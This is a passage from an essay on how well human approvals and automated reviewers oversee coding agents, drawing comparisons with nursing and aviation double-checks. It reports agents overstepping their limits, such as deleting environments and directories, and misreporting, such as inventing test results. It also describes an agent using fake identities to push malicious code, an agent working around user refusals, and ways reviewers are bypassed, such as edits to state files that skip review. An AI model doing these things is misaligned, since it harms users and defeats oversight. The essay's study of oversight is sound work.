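| Overreach prompts approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later, 16 to "never" and ten to "allow". When the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead.

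It isn't clear why this group approved so much more. People in it saw prompts only for actions they had set to "ask", so those prompts are not a fair sample. But selection alone can't explain the weaker protection, because the group also blocked less overreach in total, even counting the actions that "never" rules stopped automatically. Writing rules may have made people feel protected and so less cautious, as Sagan feared extra safeguards might. Yan's experiment can't test that explanation, although participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs.

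The result for the screening model is also discouraging. The model raised the share of prompts that were overreach from 39% to 70%, but participants blocked no more of the overreach than when they had to approve every action. If people read prompts more carefully when more of them matter, the catch rate should have risen. However, ten prompts may be too few for participants to notice the difference, and even 39% is far higher than a developer would normally encounter.

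The participants in every group still did much better than Anthropic's testers. They saw a few plain-language prompts about familiar things, such as money and private messages, and had no coding task to finish. They also had to refuse unwanted favours rather than spot destructive commands, and they may have judged some overreach to be helpful. For example, 88% of those asked to approve every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

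The study has other limits. The day was imaginary, so nobody lost money or privacy. Yan also recruited additional participants only for the group with rules. The result was similar among people who joined before this change, but only 16 of them had used the rules. The four categories were very broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride that the user needed as well as the lounge pass, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. It was less reasonable for private information, where every action in the study was overreach, although the 23 of 35 people who chose "ask" couldn't have known that in advance.

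### Asking about actions, sessions, plans or categories

Agents already combine several ways to get users' permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that 15 of 21 systems in use asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accepted written policies. These methods differ mainly in how much of the agent's work a single user decision covers.

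| Form | What the person decides | How long the answer lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | One command or edit | Once | Many prompts, often without the effect |
| Per session | A type of action or a level of freedom | Usually until the session ends | Covers later actions nobody has seen |
| Per plan | The goal and main steps | While the agent carries out the plan | Leaves out the exact commands |
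| Standing rule | A whole category of actions | Until someone changes it | Too broad, or simply asks again later |

A plan is the best place to catch a misunderstanding. In 76 of their reports, Zhong and colleagues found that the model had pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files the user wanted to archive. A developer could spot the wrong goal in a plan, if the plan reveals it and the agent follows the plan.

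But reviewing a plan can't catch a mistake in a command the agent hasn't written yet. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but the command deleted the user's home directory, which that character also stands for on many systems. The plan to delete an unwanted file would have been reasonable. Someone checking the command would have had to notice a single character, so software that shows the command's effect or keeps a backup is a better safeguard against this kind of error.

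Approving actions for a whole session avoids many prompts, but the person agrees to actions they can't yet see. The approval can also last longer than they expect. Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, did not let users revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but old ones kept it and users could reopen them.

Standing rules create the same problem over months. Every click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found no system with a principled way to narrow it again. Some designs would also learn from past approvals which actions to allow automatically. Such a system would have learned from Anthropic's testers to approve dangerous commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because people also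 click yes when they are tired or in a hurry.

Refusals need a scope too. One practitioner in the same study refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The researchers suggest letting users choose between blocking one action, such as opening a password file, and ruling out any approach that needs the password.

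Several companies now favour asking less often and only about actions with serious consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft wants agents to refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. It also describes three levels of control in OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, which asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks entirely. As with the missiles at Minot, these safeguards work only if someone or something first recognises the danger.

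## Automated reviewers and second human sign-off for agents

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model tries to recognise dangerous actions so that the developer doesn't have to. Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because developers can inspect them later with version control, software that records each change to a project.
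3. The automated reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program to run. Otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the reviewer.

The model reviews an action in up to two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews it again and reasons through the case. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But in Anthropic's 52 real cases of agents going too far, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

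If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the first stage alone would produce about 91 false blocks for every correct one, and the full review would produce about five. A false block is also less of a burden than a false alarm in a hospital, because the agent deals with it. Claude Code gives the agent the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the refusal.

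Control returns to the developer after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended and can't ask anyone, the session ends instead. Some actions never get automatic approval. For example, the reviewer should always block attempts to send code or passwords to an outsider. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

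### Why the reviewer doesn't see the agent's reasoning

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's messages, its descriptions of commands and the results of earlier actions. An agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier, and the reviewer could believe it. For the same reason, nurses doing an independent double-check don't tell each other the dose they calculated. The results of earlier actions are also a risk because they can include text from a file or web page where an attacker has planted instructions.

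Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer other combinations of information. When the reviewer also saw the agent's messages and the results, it caught fewer actions that went beyond the request. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The reviewer therefore needs the user's request to check actions against, as a nurse needs the doctor's order.

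Withholding results from the reviewer makes some actions harder to judge. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. By August 2026, Anthropic had started giving the reviewer some facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether code is about to go to a public site or whether a command would discard unsaved work. The reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of these facts.

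An agent can also pass part of its work to another agent, which then gets its instructions from the first agent, not the user. A reviewer that only compared the second agent's actions with those instructions would miss any error in them, as the barcode scanner at UCSF did when it compared the tablets with a wrong order. Auto mode therefore reviews the instructions when the first agent hands over the work. It also reviews what the second agent did before the results go back, but this second review only adds a warning.

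These precautions make the reviewer's check more independent, but not completely independent. In March 2026 the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the same company had trained both it and the agent. Swain and Guttmann expected people with similar training to make similar mistakes, and the same may be true of models.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature but uses a different boundary to decide what needs review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer agent answers requests that would otherwise go to a person, mostly requests to act outside the sandbox.

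| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead without review | Reading files, editing files in the project | Anything the sandbox already allows |
| Reviewer sees | User's messages, agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant results |
| Reviewer doesn't see | Agent's messages and reasoning, results | Agent's hidden reasoning |
| Stops after | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |

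OpenAI's reviewer could check where job abc123 came from, because it can see the results of the agent's search and look things up itself. But it reads the agent's account of what it is doing, which makes it easier to bias than Anthropic's reviewer.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how automated review reduces interruptions, using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a developer under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of those and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

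The reviewer's approval rate of 99% is higher than the 97% among Claude Code's users, but both rates are little evidence of how well actions are checked. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on artificial cases in which an agent did too much, and the reviewer denied 90.3% of them.

Anthropic and Trębacz et al. both report that adversarial testers got some harmful actions past the reviewers, and neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz et al. add that Auto-review isn't designed to stop a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or do its damage inside the sandbox.

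### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose users had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live company database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

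Harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity. In most of the manual sessions with serious harm, the user had presumably clicked yes or had a standing rule that allowed the action.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if, for example, a blocked command made a session more likely to be flagged. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode or the criteria for flagging them.

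Developers also choose their mode, and they may choose manual approval for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but turns it off when working on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more actions that could damage a live database. But Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, so an auto mode session may contain more actions that could go wrong.

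The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it doesn't show how much, and selection could explain the whole difference. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence because the reviewer and the testers judged the same commands.

### When the instructions are ambiguous

Auto mode did far worse when Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote AmPermBench, a set of 128 instructions for running and maintaining software. Each instruction made the user's goal clear but left something else vague, such as which items the agent should change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the job was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with the correct one.

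| Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's real cases and traffic | 17% | 0.4% |
| AmPermBench, actions the reviewer saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 81.0% | Not reported |

The reviewer assessed 160 actions and blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so its blocks gave no useful indication of which actions were dangerous.

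Anthropic's own study of the reviewer's mistakes suggests why vague instructions are so difficult. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the change's history. In every AmPermBench case, it is hard to tell what the user has agreed to.

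The other 93 actions (36.8%) were edits inside the project folder, which skip the reviewer. This gap mattered most in jobs to clean up leftover files, where auto mode allowed 92.9% of dangerous actions. If the usual command-line tool wasn't available, the agent often edited state files, where software records a system's current condition, and got the same effect without running a command that the reviewer would check. Version control helps only if it covers the edited file and someone notices the change before other software acts on it. *Shall We Approve?*, from October 2026, still describes file operations inside the working folder as skipping the reviewer.

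Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different work. Most real instructions are probably clearer than those in their test, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since the test in April. Developers still have good reason to say exactly what they want deleted. An instruction like "delete the three local branches I merged last week" gives the reviewer something to compare the command with.

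### What a person adds to the reviewer

A human check may catch few of the dangerous commands that the reviewer misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped six of 116 such commands, or 5.2%. Anthropic doesn't publish a combined catch rate. The last four rows of this table are calculations from its counts, and the last three also depend on assumptions.

| Who can stop a command | Stopped, out of 1,053 | Catch rate |
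|---|---|---|
| Person only | 143 | 13.6% |
| Reviewer only | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one | 943 | 89.6% |
| Either one, if their misses were unrelated | 953 | 90.5% |
| Either one, if the person stopped two-thirds of what the reviewer missed | 1,014 | 96.3% |
| Reviewer, but the person can overrule it | 137 | 13.0% |

Shared blind spots let through about ten more commands, the difference between 943 and 953. Inattention, or failure to recognise the danger, let through far more. A person who did as well on the reviewer's misses as nurses checking alone did in Westbrook's trial would have stopped about 77 of them instead of six. That estimate may be too optimistic, since a command that gets past the reviewer may be unusually hard for a careful person to catch too. The size of the shared blind spot is also uncertain, because the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11% when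 there are only six catches to go on.

The automated reviewer missed 110 of the 910 commands that testers approved (12.1%), hardly more than the 11.0% it missed overall. It therefore works well as a second check on an inattentive person, who would add almost nothing by checking after the reviewer.

The last row shows what could happen if a person had the final say over every block and released blocked commands as readily as the testers approved them. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because the testers saw no warning, whereas a developer who knows that the reviewer has just blocked a command has a reason to slow down. But the people in Yan's experiment didn't stop more overreach when a model had already screened out harmless actions, so a warning may help less than one would hope.

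OpenAI limits the damage a careless override can do. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, and the reviewer checks that retry, taking the user's approval into account. It can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Claude Code instead returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. This is riskier because it puts a person in charge of the sessions in which the reviewer blocked the most actions, but a larger share of the prompts in those sessions should be worth reading.

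Some developers personally review only certain agent actions. According to Vorwerck, a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at the robotics company Nuro checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Both see few such prompts and know the subject well, so they should be more likely to look carefully. But these are customer stories on Anthropic's website, and they include no measure of how many mistakes the two catch.

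### An AWS outage without a second approval

Many organisations require a second engineer to approve changes to important systems. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that this approval was missing when Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, disrupted part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

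Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, disputing the cause but leaving much of the account unchallenged.

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | 13 hours | Confirms a "brief" interruption without giving its length |
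| What it affected | A system that lets customers explore their costs | The same system, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| Kiro's part | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | Calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, and doesn't address the deletion |
| Cause | Engineer-level permissions and no second approval | A misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected |
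| Second outage involving AI | Yes | None at AWS |

An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second outage took place elsewhere within Amazon. Only the employees have said that approval was missing, and Amazon neither confirmed nor denied this in its rebuttal.

The incident could easily have been both user error and AI error, though Amazon described it as "user error, not AI error". The misconfigured role let the agent delete the environment, but it doesn't explain why the agent decided to. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake.

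The incident is evidence of what can happen when an agent inherits a person's permissions without the checks that normally go with them. There may have been no approval prompts, so it isn't good evidence that they fail. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, but a senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

According to both accounts, Amazon added mandatory peer review afterwards. Amazon describes it as peer review "for production access", which could mean that a colleague approves each change or only the access. A colleague who approves only the access does so before the agent has proposed deleting anything. A colleague who saw the deletion plan would have had a good chance of questioning it, provided they knew that customers were using the environment. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even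 if nobody had noticed the plan.

In a later post about separate outages in its retail business, Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. This denial is compatible with the AWS change if peer review at AWS applies to everyone who needs production access, whatever tools they use.

### Europe's rule for biometric matches

The European Union's AI Act requires two people to check one kind of AI output, the identifications made by remote biometric systems. These systems work out who someone is from a distance, usually from their face, without the person's active involvement. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that compares a person in security camera footage with a database of pictures from the internet. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity.

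Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires both people to have the necessary competence, training and authority. This would exclude a second person who is there only to sign, and resembles the US Air Force's requirement that both members of a team be able to recognise a wrong act.

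The word "separately" rules out one officer just agreeing with another, but the two checks still aren't fully independent, because both officers start from the system's answer. If the system has matched a photograph to a lookalike, both may see the resemblance and confirm the match. Checking something other than the face, such as whether the person was in another city that day, would be more likely to reveal the mistake.

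The law makes an exception to the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception could remove the second check from some of the most serious cases. The law's explanatory text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to the "specificities" of these areas. It also says that the rule should not cause unnecessary delays, and that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Such a log would show that two people confirmed the match but, like two nurses' signatures, not that either looked carefully.

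The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published that July postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Even then, Article 14(5) won't require two people to approve a coding agent's commands.

### Agent-written code that nobody else reviews

Software teams use code review as a second check. A developer proposes changes in a pull request, and a colleague reads them before anyone merges them into the project. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 merged pull requests by agents from May and June 2026, in public projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users). GitHub, which hosts the projects, showed no human reviewer other than the author for 44.3% of the pull requests.

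The share of pull requests with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, another coding tool. Chance could explain some of that range, because the sample had only 230 pull requests spread over six agents. The agents also differ in whose account they use. Some submit code under their own account, so the developer who asked for the work can count as the reviewer. Others use the developer's account, so the developer counts as the author even if they read every line. The 44.3% therefore doesn't mean that nobody read the code.

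The other 55.7% didn't necessarily get a careful review, since a reviewer on GitHub can approve code without reading it. Amplifying also couldn't count private projects, where companies may have stricter rules. Many small public projects have nobody to do a second review.

When a colleague reviews a developer's code, two people have normally thought about the change. If an agent writes the code and the developer who asked for it is the only reviewer, only one person has looked at it, even though the project's records can still show an author and a reviewer. A team that wants two people to check agent-written code would have to require a reviewer other than the developer who requested it.

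## Where the comparison fails for fast, high-volume agents

A team can ask a colleague to read every pull request because most developers produce only a few a day, but an agent can take hundreds of actions a day. Few nurses or pilots have to check a colleague's work at close to that rate.

### How long careful approval takes

One coding task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can trigger dozens of approval prompts, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. Ten such tasks a day with 50 prompts each, perhaps from several agents at once, would make 500 prompts. That number and the first two times per prompt in the table are assumptions. The third time is the average that the second nurse spent on a double-check in Sydney.

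| Time per prompt | Hours for 500 prompts | Full-time reviewers (8 hours a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, a glance | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 30 seconds, a quick read | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 6.4 minutes, a nurse's check | 53 | 6.7 |

A command may take more or less time to check than a syringe, so the last row is only a rough guide. But even a quick read of each command would take up half of a developer's day. The Sydney hospital spent more hours than this on second checks, but it divided them among the nurses who staffed 340 beds. The developer, who started the agent to save time, would have to do all the checking alone.

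A developer might be willing to spend half an hour a day on approvals, which is enough for fewer than five checks of 6.4 minutes, or about 1% of the 500 actions. A sandbox alone doesn't reduce the number of approvals that far. In OpenAI's use of Codex, 7.2% of actions needed approval to go beyond the sandbox. At that rate, a person would have to review 36 of the 500 actions. Reading them quickly would take 18 minutes, but checking each for as long as a nurse does would take nearly four hours.

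### Approval as one branch of an incident

Safety analysts often draw an accident as an event tree, which starts with a hazard and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. For an agent, the hazard might be a command that would delete a customer database. The branches would be whether the sandbox stops the command, whether the automated reviewer blocks it, whether the developer refuses it, and whether somebody can restore the data afterwards. Each branch has a probability, which may depend on what happened at earlier branches.

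With a single check and a single chance to undo the damage, the calculation is short:

expected irreversible harms = actions × dangerous share × (1 − catch rate) × irreversible share.

The irreversible share is the proportion of uncaught dangerous actions that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 100 working days, it would take 50 dangerous actions. The catch rates below are Anthropic's measurements for testers late in a session (5%), testers early in a session (17%) and its automated reviewer (89%).

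| Catch rate | Dangerous actions that go ahead | Irreversible harms if the share is 40% | If it is 10% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 19.0 | 4.75 | 0.48 |
| 17% | 41.5 | 16.6 | 4.15 | 0.42 |
| 89% | 5.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The 40% comes from Zhong and colleagues, who found partly or wholly unrecoverable damage in that share of their reports where the outcome was known. The true share is probably lower, because people mostly report disasters. The 10% and 1% are invented.

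Keeping people as alert as they were at the start of a session would prevent only about one in eight irreversible harms. Cutting the share of actions that are irreversible from 40% to 10% would prevent three in four, regardless of who does the checking. The formula assumes that checkers catch reversible and irreversible actions equally well, but developers say they check deletions more carefully.

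If people catch 5% of commands like the one that caused an incident, 19 developers in 20 would have approved it too, so addressing other causes would be more useful than retraining the developer who did. An investigation that lists "a human approved it" as a failed safeguard tends to lead to retraining, because it implies that the safeguard usually works. The approval shows who authorised the action, which may matter for deciding who is responsible, but not how much protection the company had.

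The investigator should therefore enter a measured catch rate, preferably for similar commands at a similar point in a session. If an automated reviewer had already allowed the command, the investigator should use the share of the reviewer's misses that people catch, which was about 5% in Anthropic's experiment. If the danger wasn't visible in the prompt, the rate is close to zero however careful the developer was. If a company hasn't measured a catch rate, its investigators can try a low figure and a high one, such as 5% and 50%, and see whether their recommendations change.

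### What the approver can see

A first officer can check whether the flaps are out by looking at a dial, without relying on what the captain has said. The dial can fail, but its reading comes from the flaps. By contrast, an approver usually reads a command and a description that were both written by the agent.

Asking the agent afterwards isn't a good substitute for reading a dial. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, for instance by inventing test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

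A person with other sources of information can do much better. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed after a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The institute had deliberately switched off some safety filters and given agents open internet access. In 10 of 122 attempts at one challenge, an agent did something unsanctioned on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the change, but a human reviewer caught it.

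That is a success for human review. But according to Neely, the institute also warned that in several cases the outcome had depended on people's vigilance, and that no technical barrier was in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Neely concludes that approvers need context that doesn't come from the agent. Independent double-checks in hospitals follow the same rule.

Software can supply that context, so this difference between agents and aircraft need not last. Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, works much like a flap dial because it doesn't rely on the agent's account. It also helped the agents, which noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job. YoloFS held those changes back for the user to review, though the user would still have had to spot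 the problem.

### Small choices that settle a large one

Several harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a report, saves the report in a shared folder, and a day later makes the folder public so that a contractor can open a different file. A developer who saw one prompt at a time could reasonably approve all three steps, and the customer list would become public. Airlines address this problem by checking the plane's condition shortly before takeoff, regardless of the steps that led to it. A prompt about a single command doesn't check the combined result of all the steps.

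The best evidence that small steps can decide a large question comes from a randomised trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Fifty professional analysts worked with Claude Code to estimate whether an advisory programme had made the farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, and then to recommend expanding or ending the programme.

In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), each analyst made four choices before reaching a recommendation, such as whether to measure the crop per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. Each choice had two defensible answers. For each choice, and for the recommendation itself, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

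On the four choices, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would match it half the time by chance. We would therefore expect 86% if the agent decided 72% of the choices and the analysts made the other 28% on their own, matching it on half of those.

The agent's position on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper on the trial, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This was an exploratory analysis of 50 people, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, a manager who questioned only the recommendation would have missed most of the agent's influence.

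The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed the agent's influence either. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Both answers to each question were defensible, so none of this shows that the analysts would have accepted a wrong or dangerous one. Some may have found the agent's argument convincing. Working with the agent also seems to have improved the analyses. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and they took 65 minutes instead of 90. If the two groups were comparable, that is a large benefit and a good reason for people to keep deferring to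 the agent.

The trial had other limits. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report, notes that the researchers had explicitly told the agent to take sides, that the trial had only one task, and that the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience. An ordinary agent may argue less firmly. But the result is still a problem for anyone who relies on approvals, because a signature under a recommendation is supposed to show that a second person considered it, and in this trial the signature often reflected the agent's view.

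### Approvers who have stopped doing the work

A nurse who checks a colleague's dose also prepares doses every day, and a pilot who monitors can also fly the plane. The Air Force requires each member of a two-person team to be able to recognise a wrong act. Coding agents have no such requirement for the people who approve their actions. Someone who has never programmed can ask an agent to build a website and will get the same prompts as a security engineer.

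Experts can also get worse at oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies design agents weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, yet they have to step in when the machine can't handle a case, and those cases are usually the hardest.

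Their argument about agents goes roughly as follows. The user has a job to finish and must also oversee the agent doing it. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and in a form that is easier for software to process than for a person to read. Since the user rarely needs to step in, they pay less attention and gradually lose skill. They then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

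Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later models on it. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. Training could then favour such summaries, even if nobody intended it, and make careful review harder still. This mechanism is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility and don't measure it.

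The evidence for the rest is uneven. The cited initial findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model are weak evidence about whether a developer can spot a bad command. Reports from developers who find the work stultifying are more relevant, but provide little evidence of how much skill anyone lost. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment has several possible causes besides fatigue.

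They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The research on nurses suggests a further reply, which is that a developer whose last 500 prompts were harmless will adapt by clicking yes sooner.

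Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they warn that a fluent explanation can persuade people to approve something they shouldn't. The judgment-calls trial supports this warning, since its agent gave honest reasons and the analysts adopted them.

Their remedies include breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and choosing an overseer who doesn't benefit from the approval. The last would rule out the usual arrangement, in which the developer waiting for the result also answers the prompts. Breaks and rotation look less promising for command prompts, because the table shows little gain from raising a 5% catch rate back to 17%. Practice may matter more over the years, especially for people who investigate incidents or review plans.

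### One error in many agents

When a model misreads a common type of instruction, every agent that runs on it may make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a nurse who misreads a child's weight gives the wrong dose to one child.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per day of wiping a database. If the errors are unrelated, the company can expect about one wiped database a day, and more than five on fewer than one day in 1,000. A small team could keep up with the repairs. If all the agents share a flaw that appears only when some outside service changes, the company might lose nothing for 999 days and then lose 1,000 databases at once. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but only the second could ruin the company.

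Copies of an agent make very similar choices. When the researchers in the judgment-calls trial gave the agent no side to argue for, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Random choice would produce any particular set of five about 3% of the time. Ten analyses that agree may therefore be little more informative than one. The researchers warn, as 凤凰网 reports, that many teams using one model could reach a false consensus, and that this could make reviews of AI safety less independent.

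Errors at hospitals and air bases can also come from a shared source. One outdated set of documents misled everyone at Minot, and a software default turned the Septra order at UCSF into an overdose. Copies of an agent share errors more closely and spread them faster, but developers can correct every copy at once, while a hospital has to retrain its nurses one by one.

Repetition also gives people more chances to notice a dangerous command. If 50 developers each see the same one and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing it, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. A company that pooled refusals could then pause the other agents. But Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all prompts, so a single refusal is weak evidence of danger unless the company knows the reason for it.

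### Pausing, rehearsing and undoing

Most software work is easier to delay or redo than work in a hospital ward or cockpit, which is the main reason to expect that people could oversee agents better than they oversee either. A patient in cardiac arrest can't wait for a committee to approve treatment, and a crew can't repeat a takeoff to check whether the flaps were set correctly.

A developer can leave an agent paused overnight with little harm, have it try a risky command on a copy of the data first, run it in a sandbox, or restore yesterday's files from version control. Each of these reduces the irreversible share in the formula without asking anyone to pay closer attention. Few hospitals could halve the share of drug errors that do permanent harm just by changing a setting.

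These options are less complete than they sound. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew whether the damage could be repaired, it was easy to fix in 31% of cases and took substantial effort in 29%, often because the user had to restore a backup. In 42% of cases, the harm reached outside the project folder, where version control usually doesn't help. Leaked secrets made up 17%. The owner of a leaked password can change it, but only after learning of the leak. In 8% of the cases where the researchers could judge the user's awareness, the user never found out.

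Sandboxes also get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic calls them safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites and project builds. When a command fails in the sandbox, some products offer to rerun it outside. Repeated offers can cause approval fatigue and lead users to turn off the sandbox, a safeguard meant to make approvals unnecessary.

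Pausing for approval can also do harm when an agent is working on a live system. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both unusable. Such jobs need a human decision before they start rather than a prompt partway through. They also need a tested way to undo the changes.

### Plans, boundaries and irreversible acts

Many people who accept that approval prompts work badly reach a different conclusion than Mitchell and colleagues. They would put less effort into keeping people attentive to commands and instead have them make decisions where they are more useful: what the agent should do, what it may access or change, and whether it may take a few irreversible steps.

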